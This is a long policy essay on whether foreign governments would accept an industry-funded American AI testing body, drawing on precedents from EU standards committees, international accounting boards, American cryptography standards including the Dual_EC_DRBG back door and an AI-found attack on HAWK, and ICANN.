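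These figures show which country each person represents but not who employs them. The centre points out that an American company with offices in several countries could supply experts to each country's delegation. Corporate Europe Observatory found that this happens in Europe, where people from Microsoft regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. American companies may therefore have considerably more presence in these bodies than the American share of posts suggests. That would weaken any argument an American official made from these figures that ISO gives the United States too little say.

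A seat is also weak evidence of what its holder achieves. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 members followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Five well-paid specialists from one company, or a few determined consumer advocates, could outweigh dozens of people who attend only occasionally.

A majority on a standards committee can still lose an important argument. American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing ISO/IEC standard for managing AI, edited by a Microsoft employee, as the European standard for quality management. Other experts objected that it dealt with organisations and their processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. It also treated risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line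 and depart from it where the law required. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that this suited the companies. But the Act gave the companies' opponents a fixed public requirement to judge the draft against.

### What this means for the objection to industry funding

A government that refused every standard written mainly by company employees would have to refuse much of what ISO, IEC and CEN produce. A government that relies on those bodies therefore needs a more specific objection to SAFA than its industry funding.

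One possible concern is that so few companies would fund SAFA. Each of its three founders might supply a third of its budget, whereas Microsoft's four identified employees were about 7% of the corporate members found on JTC 21. A wide committee includes companies that buy AI as well as companies that sell it, and their interests often conflict. SAFA's founders compete with one another, but all three would gain from tests that their smaller rivals could not afford.

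SAFA's founders would pay the people who judge their models, whereas companies on European and international committees mostly pay for their own experts' time and travel. Those companies can withdraw their experts, but they don't pay the other members' salaries. JTC 21's drafts also need the Commission's approval before they gain legal effect, while SAFA has no public supervisor.

Corporate Europe Observatory, however, would say that governments already trust industry too much. Governments' acceptance of standards does not prove that this trust is justified, especially since trade law pushes them towards international standards. The AI Act is also the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show that products respect fundamental rights, so decades of relying on industry to set standards for things like the strength of toys are a weak precedent.

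## How states adopted a private board's accounting standards

Accounting is a closer precedent than toys for what an American AI body would ask of other countries. More than 140 countries and territories now require companies to use standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private board that companies help to fund. The foundation that runs the board works mainly from London but is incorporated in the US state of Delaware, which has not stopped other countries from relying on it.

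The United States has its own private board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), whose rules no other large economy requires. The FASB and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) employ similar experts and have written several standards together, so the IASB's wider reach probably has more to do with who controls each board than with skill.

### A national board and an international one

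In 1973, FASB replaced an 18-member board that the American accounting profession controlled. Its seven full-time members were supposed to act for the people who read accounts, mainly investors. FASB's authority over companies that sell shares to the public comes from the SEC, which recognises its standards under securities law and has sometimes refused them. Like FINRA, FASB is therefore a private rule-maker with a strong public supervisor. *Evolution of the relationship between the U.S. financial accounting standards* (Kirsch, 2012) uses archives and interviews to trace FASB's dealings with the international board.

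Accountants' institutes from nine countries set up the IASB's predecessor, the International Accounting Standards Committee, in the same year. It had a small staff in London and part-time members who met three or four times a year. No regulator backed it. Hans Burggraaff, who chaired it in the early 1980s, told Kirsch that the members gradually realised they needed support from companies, investors, national standard-setters and regulators to get their standards followed.

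The SEC was the most important regulator because foreign companies wanted to sell shares in New York without preparing a second set of accounts. In 1995 the committee agreed with IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, to complete a core set of standards that regulators might then endorse, though the SEC promised only to consider them.

### The redesign of 2000–2001

By the late 1990s the committee needed a new structure, but its two most powerful audiences disagreed about what it should be. The European Commission favoured a part-time board of 27 members representing different parts of the world, under a full-time chair. The SEC wanted a small, full-time board of technical experts, much like FASB.

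The Americans had a better alternative than the Europeans. The SEC threatened to encourage a competing body. Stig Enevoldsen, the committee's chairman at the time, recalled that FASB had also threatened to become the international standard-setter itself. The standard-setters of Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States already met as a group, which could have become the competing body. Europe's position was weaker, partly because many European companies could already use FASB's rules for their group accounts. The Commission also sent an uncompromising letter, which convinced the working party on the redesign that it could not meet European demands.

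An American member of the committee then negotiated the details with the SEC by telephone. The SEC was willing to support the resulting text publicly, so the committee could not change anything important in it. The committee approved the text unanimously in November 1999.

The trustees chose the new board's 14 members, 12 of them full-time, for their expertise. Europeans got some geographic balance among the 19 trustees, who also raised the board's money. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, led the committee that picked the first trustees. IAS Plus' *Members of the Nominating Committee (2000)* lists British, French, German and Hong Kong members beside him, but nobody from the European Commission or Japan. Ten of the first 14 board members came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or South Africa. Even voting together, the other four could not block a standard, because eight votes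 were enough to pass one.

The United States had shaped an international board to its liking without promising to use the board's standards. In June 2000, before the new board existed, the European Commission proposed that every company with publicly traded shares in the EU should use the international standards by 2005. FASB's rules were the obvious alternative, but Europe had no say in them. It had some say in the international board and could give itself the right to reject the board's standards.

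### How a private text becomes European law

Since January 2005, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* has required companies whose shares or bonds trade on a regulated EU market to use international accounting standards in their consolidated accounts, which treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business. The requirement covers only standards that the EU has endorsed.

After the IASB issues a standard, EFRAG, a private advisory group which includes analysts, auditors, academics and company representatives, judges whether it is technically sound. The Commission then makes a proposal to a committee of officials from the member states, who approve it by a qualified majority, weighted so that a few large countries can't decide alone. The European Parliament at first gave only an opinion, but since a 2008 amendment it has had three months to block a standard on certain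 legal grounds.

If nobody blocks the text, the Commission adopts it as a regulation and publishes it in full in every official EU language. The regulation then binds companies directly, without a further vote in national parliaments.

Europe can accept a standard only if accounts that follow it give a true and fair view of a company and the information is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. The standard must also be "conducive to the European public good", which leaves room for politics. Under the regulation, the Commission is to consider the competitive position of European companies when it comments on the IASB's drafts. It is also to brief the member states while the IASB is still drafting, so that Europe can try to change a text before it has to accept or refuse it.

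### The partial refusal of 2004

The EU first used its power of refusal on IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. The standard required companies to report many of these at fair value, roughly what they would sell for at the time, rather than at their original cost.

One provision let a company report almost any of its financial assets or debts at fair value. If a company owed €100 million on its bonds and investors' doubts that it could pay reduced the bonds' market value to €80 million, the company could report a profit of €20 million because its prospects had worsened. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors objected, and EU company law already forbade companies from valuing all their debts this way.

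Another provision restricted how banks could account for hedges, which are investments that offset a risk. European banks complained that they could not treat their customers' deposits as a single portfolio to hedge, and that their reported profits would therefore swing even when their risks cancelled out.

After nearly three years of argument without agreement, the Commission considered endorsing part of IAS 39, exempting banks from it, or delaying it. In November 2004, with the member states' backing, it endorsed the standard without the two disputed sets of provisions. In its explanation of these "carve-outs", published in Mondo Visione's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2005), the Commission held that it could remove provisions only if the rest of the standard still worked without them. It could not rewrite the text or add to it.

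The refusal influenced the standard's text. Mondo Visione's *Accounting standards* reports that the IASB narrowed the fair value option and that the Commission endorsed the revised version in 2005. The hedging carve-out, which the Commission had also called temporary, was still in EU law two decades later.

A country that alters a shared standard can lose some of the benefit of sharing it, even if it has the legal right to make the change. Companies that used the European version of the international standards had to say that they followed them "as adopted by the EU", so investors could see that their accounts might differ from others. When the SEC later began to accept accounts under the international standards, it accepted only the full version.

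### Eight days in October 2008

The next test came during the financial crisis, when market prices for many bonds and loans collapsed. International standards required banks to use those prices to value assets they held for trading. American rules let a bank move an asset out of the trading category in rare circumstances, and European governments wanted the same for their banks.

The change could make a bank look much healthier. Suppose a bank held a bond worth €90 million on 1 July and €70 million on 30 September. If it moved the bond out of the trading category as of 1 July, it could avoid reporting the €20 million fall, unless it concluded that the borrower was likely to default.

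EU finance ministers demanded equal treatment on 7 October. The Commission had a law ready that would have made the change without the IASB. According to CFO, that law would in effect have let banks avoid fair-value losses, whereas the American rule limited such moves and required banks to disclose them. The IASB chose a version of the American rule and issued it on 13 October, after its trustees let it skip public consultation. EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* records that the advisory group also skipped consultation and approved the change the next day. The member states voted unanimously for it on 15 October, and the Commission made it law the same day, backdated to 1 July.

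Members of the British Parliament asked the IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, whether he had been "spineless". He replied that a unilateral European change would have left accounting there "totally out of control" and ended any hope of agreement with the United States. Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* reported that he had considered resigning. According to Compliance Week, he conceded that the episode had undermined the board's independence. Later that month, the Commission asked for three more changes in time for the year-end accounts.

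Fiechter (2011), in *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, examined 219 European banks and found that about a third used the option extensively. Among banks that used it, the average return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) rose from −1.4% to 1.3%. Their loans and bonds had not changed, but an investor who saw only the headline figures would have thought the banks were profitable instead of loss-making. *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* found that the resulting boost to banks' capital was temporary.

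Tweedie may have been right that refusing would have produced something worse. But the IASB's concession to Europe changed the standard for every country that used it. A right to reject a standard usually protects only its holder, but a market as large as the EU can also use it to change the rules for others. Jamaica has the same legal right, but the IASB would be very unlikely to give up its consultation over a weekend to keep Jamaica from using it.

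### A board of public authorities

Securities regulators had proposed closer public supervision of the IASB before the crisis. In January 2009 the foundation created a Monitoring Board of public authorities, whose first members were the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and IOSCO. The IFRS Foundation's *Draft report on the first part of the constitution* describes the Monitoring Board as an international version of the link between national standard-setters and their regulators.

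Authorities from Brazil, Britain, China and South Korea have joined the Monitoring Board since it was founded. The Monitoring Board approves the appointment of trustees and checks that they do their job. The trustees appoint the IASB, which decides what the standards say. No government official can veto a standard before the IASB issues it, though countries may refuse it afterwards.

The 2009 reforms also restored the geographic representation that the SEC had resisted ten years earlier. The IASB was to grow to 16 members, with four each from Europe, North America, and Asia and Oceania, one each from Africa and South America, and two from anywhere. Tweedie had told The Accountant that he expected pressure for such a change, because nine of the 14 members came from Europe and North America while the standards had spread to 109 countries. Expertise was enough to get the board started, but as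 its standards gained users, demands for a say in choosing its members grew stronger. The trustees have since decided to shrink the board to ten members by the end of 2028, mainly to save money, which will make the seats harder to divide among regions.

### Who pays the boards

Both boards relied on donations at first. As early as 1975, when the SEC seemed ready to follow an international proposal that FASB had not considered, FASB's chairman warned that this could weaken his board's authority and cost it financial support.

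The new international foundation opened in 2001 with promises of more than $75 million over five years. That February its chairman, Paul Volcker, had asked the energy company Enron for $100,000 a year for five years. An e-mail from Enron's auditor, which US Senate investigators published after the company collapsed, said that Enron wanted more influence over accounting rules. Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the money would bring "any formal or informal access to this process". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame*, Enron apparently pledged the money but never paid it. The e-mail is good evidence that Enron hoped to buy influence, but nothing in it suggests that the trustees offered influence in return for donations.

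In response to Enron and similar scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced the donations that funded FASB with a compulsory levy on publicly traded companies. The levy protected FASB from donors more than from politicians. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* reported that in 2025 the Republican-led Congress threatened the board's budget over new income tax disclosure rules.

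The international foundation, now called the IFRS Foundation after its International Financial Reporting Standards, has no power to tax anyone. It also funds a newer board for sustainability reporting, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives each board's income:

| Source in 2025, £ million | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions through countries | 13.5 | 14.3 |
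| Companies, accounting firms and others | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Philanthropies | less than 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Licences, publications and other sales | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Total | 28.3 | 37.8 |

Some governments and national accounting bodies collect their contributions "through countries" from companies, so not all of this money is public. Combined public and private contributions were £4.9 million from Canada, £4.8 million from Britain, £4.5 million from Germany, £4.1 million from China, £3.7 million from the United States and £3.2 million from Japan. The European Commission gave another £2.6 million. The American money came from charitable foundations, companies and the accountants' institute, and none came from the federal government.

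No country supplied as much as 8% of the foundation's income. Each of the four largest accounting firms gave about 1% directly, though they also paid licence fees and gave more through national schemes. Losing any one of these funders would hurt the foundation far less than losing one of its three founders would hurt SAFA. The foundation's reserves of £49 million would cover about nine months of its spending.

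This system's weakness is that countries can use the standards without paying. Just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the IASB's standards help to fund it, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Trustees discuss strategic priorities transformation programme* (2025). Some contributors have reduced or ended their payments, and inflation has eroded the value of the rest. The foundation returned to surplus in 2025, but only after cutting its staff from 369 to 321.

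### Adoption everywhere but at home

More countries require the standards than have examined them closely. Few have a review body like EFRAG, and adopting the standards saves a small country the expense of writing its own. The World Bank has also encouraged poorer countries to use them. Among the larger economies, Japan lets companies choose the international standards, and China writes its own, which closely follow the international ones.

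American companies may not use the IASB's international standards in the accounts they file with the SEC. In 2002 FASB and the IASB agreed to make their standards compatible, and they wrote several together, including rules for mergers. In 2008 the SEC published a roadmap for switching to the international standards, but it never made the switch. Since 2007, foreign companies that sell shares in the United States have been able to file accounts under the full international standards without restating their figures under FASB's rules.

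That permission gives the United States influence over standards it does not require. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the agency might reconsider the permission if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding" (Thomson Reuters, *SEC may reconsider foreign companies use of global accounting standards in US*, 2025). He also urged the IFRS Foundation to put accounting ahead of the ISSB's work on sustainability. If the SEC withdrew the permission, a German or Brazilian company would bear the consequences of a dispute over the London-based foundation's priorities.

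The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a non-profit in San Francisco, took a different route abroad, through a merger. It had written standards for reporting the environmental and social risks that matter to investors in each industry. In 2022 its parent organisation merged into the IFRS Foundation, whose International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) now maintains the SASB standards and has proposed a thorough revision of them. Companies that use the ISSB's own standards must consider SASB's but need not follow them.

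More than 45 jurisdictions use the ISSB's standards in some form, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*. The American text reached this wider audience after SASB's staff gave up control of it. SAFA's founders could also give up control of their tests, but unlike SASB's staff, they would be giving up a say over their own products.

### How far accounting resembles AI testing

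Everyday use constantly tests accounting standards. Thousands of companies apply them every year, and investors, lenders and tax authorities compare the results with what they know from other sources. When a company that reported healthy profits goes bankrupt, people ask which rule allowed it to report them. Flaws can still take years to emerge, as they did with the partnerships Enron used to hide its debts under American rules. But if a test missed an AI model's ability to help build a weapon, the error might not become visible until somebody used the weapon.

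The IASB also debates its standards in public and publishes every draft. EFRAG could judge IAS 39 because its members could read the standard and ask banks how it would affect their accounts. If a similar group saw a held-out AI test in confidence, the member states would still be voting on a test that only their advisers had seen.

Endorsement is also slow when people disagree. The IASB issued the replacement for IAS 39 in July 2014, and the EU endorsed it in November 2016. If an AI body revised its tests every quarter, a version endorsed at that pace would be nine revisions out of date. The eight-day change in 2008 was possible because European governments already knew what they wanted and everyone agreed to skip consultation. In AI, an urgent change might make a test stricter after a dangerous discovery, and the affected companies would have strong reason to resist it.

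Countries also gave the IASB less authority than SAFA might ask for. The IASB does not audit companies, license auditors or decide who may sell shares. Each country leaves those jobs to its own regulators and courts, so a Korean company that breaks an international standard answers to Korean authorities. A government could likewise adopt SAFA's rules for reporting incidents or qualifying auditors and enforce them itself, since the rules would be public and need not change often.

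## How allies treated American cryptography and computer-security standards

Computer security resembles frontier AI more closely than accounting does, because intelligence agencies have a stake in it and some of the evidence is secret. America's allies have accepted some American computer-security standards and refused others. Most of these standards came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund NIST, so its record can show how other countries treat a national body but is poor evidence of how industry funding would affect that treatment.

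### From the Orange Book to shared certificates

In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Each of its seven classes specified a list of security features and how deeply a system had to be examined. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, ran the evaluations. The criteria mainly concerned keeping military secrets from people without clearance, so they were less suited to a bank worried about someone altering its records.

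France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain published rival criteria in 1990, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Under ITSEC, a developer could choose a product's security features, and an evaluator separately graded the assurance that they worked, from E0 to E6. Manufacturers that sold in both Europe and the United States now faced two evaluations of the same product, and Canada had its own criteria too.

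In 1993 the six countries began to merge their texts into the Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC published as an international standard in 1999. The Common Criteria kept the European separation of features from assurance. The Europeans had shown they could manage without the American criteria, and this helped them gain a joint role in writing the replacement.

The Common Criteria's assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. Under an arrangement of 2000, members accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4. At that level, evaluators study a product's design and at least part of its source code. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* distinguishes authorising participants, which issue certificates, from consuming participants, which only accept them. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from other members watch its certification body at work. A member may still decline a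 certificate when it needs a product to protect classified information.

In 2014 the members lowered the general limit to EAL2. EAL4 evaluations had been slow and expensive, and they depended so much on each laboratory's judgement that certificates from two countries might not mean the same thing. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that a German certificate above the limit now counts abroad only up to the limit. Members can go above EAL2 if an evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile. Experts from several countries write each profile, which sets requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a firewall. *IEC 15408*, a reference article on the criteria, records a complaint that no permanently staffed organisation monitors compliance.

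European governments trust one another more than this, and their own agreement, SOG-IS (2010), allowed recognition at higher levels for products such as smart cards. The EU has since created a certification scheme by regulation, and the Swedish certification body CSEC has published procedures for running it alongside the wider arrangement.

Testing whether an AI model deceives its users takes at least as much judgement as an EAL4 evaluation. Countries might therefore recognise American results on narrow, fully specified tests long before they accept a general finding that a model is safe.

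### A secret cipher and an open contest

NIST's predecessor adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA had influenced its design, and critics argued from the start that its 56-bit key was too short, but banks around the world used it. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recalls that ISO voted in 1986 to make DES an international standard, although the United States voted against it. ISO then decided for a time not to standardise ciphers at all. Countries will evidently use a foreign standard from a fairly closed process if they have nothing better.

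The next American cipher, SKIPJACK, did much worse abroad. The US government announced it in 1993 but kept its design classified. The cipher would run only inside a tamper-resistant chip, and the government would have access to spare keys so that agents with a court order could read messages. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine SKIPJACK, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid, who worked on cryptography at NIST, writes that few people changed their minds. American manufacturers feared that nobody abroad would buy products if the US government had a key to them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the spare-key system, and by 2001 the government had all but abandoned it.

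The experts seem to have been right about the cipher. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, cryptographers considered it strong for the length of its key. But the experts' review did not settle the objection to the spare keys, and in 1993 nobody else could check their findings. A panel of experts chosen by an American AI body could face the same disbelief, even if its findings were correct.

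NIST ran its next search as an open international contest. It received 21 entries in 1998. Fifteen were complete, and ten of those came from outside the United States, including one each from Japan, South Korea and Costa Rica. Entrants had to submit their full designs for publication, with an analysis of known attacks. NIST had no money for outside research, so it relied on academics who could build their reputations by breaking a rival's cipher.

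By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidate ciphers. NIST asked attendees which ciphers should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, received 77 votes in favour and one against, while LOKI97, from Australia, received one in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but the top five became the finalists: Rijndael, three American ciphers, and one by designers from Britain, Israel and Norway. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. ISO included AES in its encryption standard in 2005.

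By 2020 more than 5,700 AES implementations had passed American validation, according to NIST's *AES Development*. The size of the US government market and the free licence probably explain some of that success. Foreign governments had no vote on the winner, which NIST chose alone. But cryptographers abroad could attack every candidate in public, so NIST could not easily have chosen a weak one.

Smid writes that NIST worried the NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate, and that NIST would then have to reject the candidate without saying why. The two agencies discussed this problem and found no good answer, but it never arose. It would be more likely to arise in AI. For example, the US National Laboratories might find that a South Korean model gave dangerous help with a weapon, and the American body could then have to fail the model without showing South Korea the evidence.

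### A back door in an international standard

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys. A generator stretches a short random secret into a long stream of numbers. In 2006, NIST published a generator from the NSA, Dual_EC_DRBG, as a standard.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a number, but nobody can feasibly recover the number from the result. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point *s*Q and uses the horizontal coordinate of *s*P as its next secret.

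If the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they can take one output and try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing part until one gives the right point *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the next secret and therefore every later output. Nobody can tell from the points alone whether the person who chose them kept *d*.

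*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG became part of an international standard. In 2003 a joint ISO and IEC committee had a draft on random numbers that did not include the generator, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved it. The American delegation objected to the whole draft and attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard that included the generator in 2005.

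NIST staff had doubts about the generator. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q could have been produced in a different way, which would have made a back door much harder to build. The NSA had rejected this and told him not to discuss it in public. Kelsey's notes on an earlier draft show that he had reached the limit of his expertise and was asking the NSA's mathematicians for help. NIST went ahead with the generator in 2006, even though researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had already shown that its output was biased.

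In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a conference. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Dozens of commercial software libraries still offered the generator. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of them.

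NIST and ISO both dropped Dual_EC_DRBG. Threatpost reported that Ron Rivest, a cryptographer whom NIST asked to help review its procedures, thought few people might have used the generator but called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable". The review panel also included a Belgian professor, Bart Preneel. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, drew on the panel's advice and recommended open contests, more in-house specialists, and enough independence for NIST to reject the NSA's advice.

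Foreign countries could vote on this standard in ISO but did not use their votes to keep the generator out. Voting is a weak safeguard when delegates depend on the proposer for expertise. A public supervisor of SAFA would be weak for the same reason if its staff had to ask the AI companies whether a test was sound.

### The refusal of Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013, and the United States proposed them the next year for an ISO and IEC standard on encryption for small devices. Unlike SKIPJACK, both were open to inspection. By 2018 nobody had published an attack on the full version of either.

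Experts from Germany, Japan and Israel nevertheless objected to the NSA's ciphers. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters report from 2017, quotes the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman as saying, "I don't trust the designers". A German delegate wrote that all seven of his country's experts were very concerned, and asked how ISO could expect people to trust algorithms from an agency that had compromised an earlier standard. Opponents also complained that the designers had not published their own analysis and that there was no clear need for the ciphers. A former head of the NSA's defensive division thought the complaint about need might be fair. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but he accepted that trust in American officials was "now non-existent".

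In the first country vote, 15 national bodies were in favour and eight against, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The NSA then issued an explanation of the design and withdrew the smaller versions, and a second vote passed by 15 to seven. Critics found that the explanation mostly cited outside research. When they asked whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks, its representatives refused to answer. A third vote went 14 to eight. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project and four to continue, with four abstaining.

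The committee's members could not agree that they knew enough about the ciphers to trust them, but the committee said its decision was not a judgement on their quality. An agency with a better reputation than the NSA might have been allowed to explain less, so it is hard to tell a reaction to the NSA's past from an ordinary technical objection.

The refusal was also incomplete. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency tags in November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan. Genorma, a standards catalogue, lists the Simon standard under a different subcommittee, which deals with automatic identification. If one committee refuses a standard, its sponsor may find another that will accept it, so a government that relied on ISO's approval would need to know which experts had approved the standard.

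### Post-quantum standards

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods computers now use to agree on secret keys and sign messages over the internet. NIST opened a worldwide contest for replacements in 2016 and published the first three resulting standards in August 2024. Most designers of ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on keys, worked in Europe.

European governments accepted NIST's choices and added to them. *Europe's New Cryptographic Rulebook Just Made PQC Official* (Ivezic, 2025) reported that the EU's cybersecurity certification group put ML-KEM on its recommended list in April 2025. The group also recommended FrodoKEM, which NIST had declined to standardise. FrodoKEM's keys are roughly ten times as large as ML-KEM's, but its security depends on a mathematical problem with less structure for an attacker to exploit. The group advised developers to combine ML-KEM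 with an established older method, so that an attacker would have to break both.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC* lists this combination as mandatory in the EU and Germany but not in the United States or Britain. Germany also recommends a third method, Classic McEliece, and the Netherlands recommends it for internet traffic. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, records that Malaysia is developing its own algorithms and Japan is monitoring NIST's work.

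These additions cost companies money. After *Update of BSI Technical Guideline* (Hemmert, 2024) announced changes to Germany's recommendations, John Mattsson replied on the same mailing list that global companies needed a small set of algorithms that everyone trusted. ISO might make some of the additions less regional. *BSI Status of quantum computer development* (Hoerder, 2023) passed on reports that ISO was working on FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece as well as NIST's choices.

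A country could treat an American AI test as Germany treats ML-KEM, by requiring both it and a test of its own. Suppose the American test misses one dangerous model in ten and a Dutch test misses one in five. If their errors are unrelated, only one dangerous model in 50 would pass both. The real figure would be higher because the two tests would probably share some blind spots. Developers would also have to pass two tests.

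China, which already had its own ciphers for government and commercial use, went further in February 2025, when its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for a new generation of algorithms. An open contest in the United States therefore did not persuade the country's main rival to rely on the result, even though Chinese experts could read and attack every entry.

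### The withdrawal of HAWK

NIST's search for more signature methods severely tested open review in July 2026. HAWK, one of the schemes in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), had survived two years of expert review. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) says many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, which NIST had selected earlier.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, but had not found a usable one. The model found one with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

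For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for researchers, the expected work of recovering a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The full-size versions remained impractical to attack. But the designers confirmed that the attack had cut HAWK's security margin so far that they would need to double its parameters or change the design in some other way, either of which would make it uncompetitive. They withdrew it on 29 July.

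The designers could verify the result without relying on Anthropic, because the program produced a key, used it to sign a message, and checked the signature with NIST's own software. A second discovery, a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, was harder to verify because the attack was too large to run in full. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

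HAWK's withdrawal also changes how much open review can reassure other countries. Publishing a design gives countries an equal chance of finding flaws only if their experts have similar tools. A government without access to the strongest AI models may now find fewer flaws in the same design than an American company can.

### Openness and secret AI tests

Outsiders' ability to compete and check the work helps explain which American cryptography spread and which did not:

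| Algorithm | Who could compete | What outsiders could check | Reception abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPJACK | No contest | Very little until 1998 | Little demand |
| AES | Anyone | The full design and the published attacks | ISO adopted it |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | No contest | The method, but not where its points came from | ISO adopted it, then withdrew it |
| Simon and Speck | No contest | The full design, but only part of the designers' analysis | ISO refused them for small devices and accepted them for tags |
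| ML-KEM | Anyone | The full design and the published attacks | The EU accepted it in combination with an older method |

The algorithms that won open contests were also the easiest to check, so the table cannot show which feature mattered most. DES spread widely without a fully open process, at a time when countries had few alternatives.

Open entry would be the easiest feature for an AI body to copy. SAFA could invite researchers from any country to propose test methods and reward others for finding ways to cheat them. The public AI institutes, some of which have already tested models together, could also enter. Foreigners would then have helped write the method, even if only a few people saw the final test questions.

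Outsiders would find an AI body's tests harder to check. Cryptographers normally publish a cipher and keep only the key secret, because users can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked cipher. An AI body would be doing much the same if it withheld only its test questions. Before each use, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. It could release the questions after retiring them, so that outsiders could judge whether they had been fair. This would not work for questions about biological weapons, which would stay dangerous to publish, even though other governments would most want reassurance about those.

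A failure is also easier to confirm than a pass. If American testers got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, they could show the answer in confidence to a foreign government's experts. They would have nothing comparable to show for a model that passed, just as nobody can demonstrate that a cipher will never be broken. Cryptographers deal with this by letting people attack a cipher for years before anyone relies on it. Hassabis's plan would give testers up to 30 days with each frontier model, and most of the results other countries would be asked to accept would be passes.

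A foreign government could use a veto well only if its own experts had seen the test questions and run them on the model. The US government chose the five people who reviewed SKIPJACK, but for AI tests each foreign government could send its own reviewers, who would keep the questions secret but could say publicly whether they were satisfied. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement already let foreign experts watch their certification bodies at work, although those experts examine evaluations of firewalls and smart cards, and seldom anything a host government would consider a danger to national security.

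## Private internet bodies under one country's law

Even if foreign experts checked every test SAFA ran, an American court or agency could still tell SAFA what to do. Several private organisations that keep the internet working have the same weakness, because people everywhere rely on them while one country's law binds them. Other countries, and sometimes the organisations themselves, have tried various remedies.

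### ICANN and the Commerce Department

Domain names such as example.org work because computers everywhere consult the same address book. Its top level is the root zone file, which lists endings such as .org and .br and the computers that hold the records for each. Whoever controls the file could in principle delete a country's ending, and the websites and email addresses that use it would gradually stop working.

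In 1998 the US government gave the job of coordinating this system to ICANN, newly incorporated in California. ICANN is funded mostly by fees, which are generally about 25 cents a year for each name under endings such as .com, according to Domain Mondo (2016). The Commerce Department kept some control through a contract. Whenever ICANN wanted to change the root zone file, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedure and then authorised the American company Verisign to make the change.

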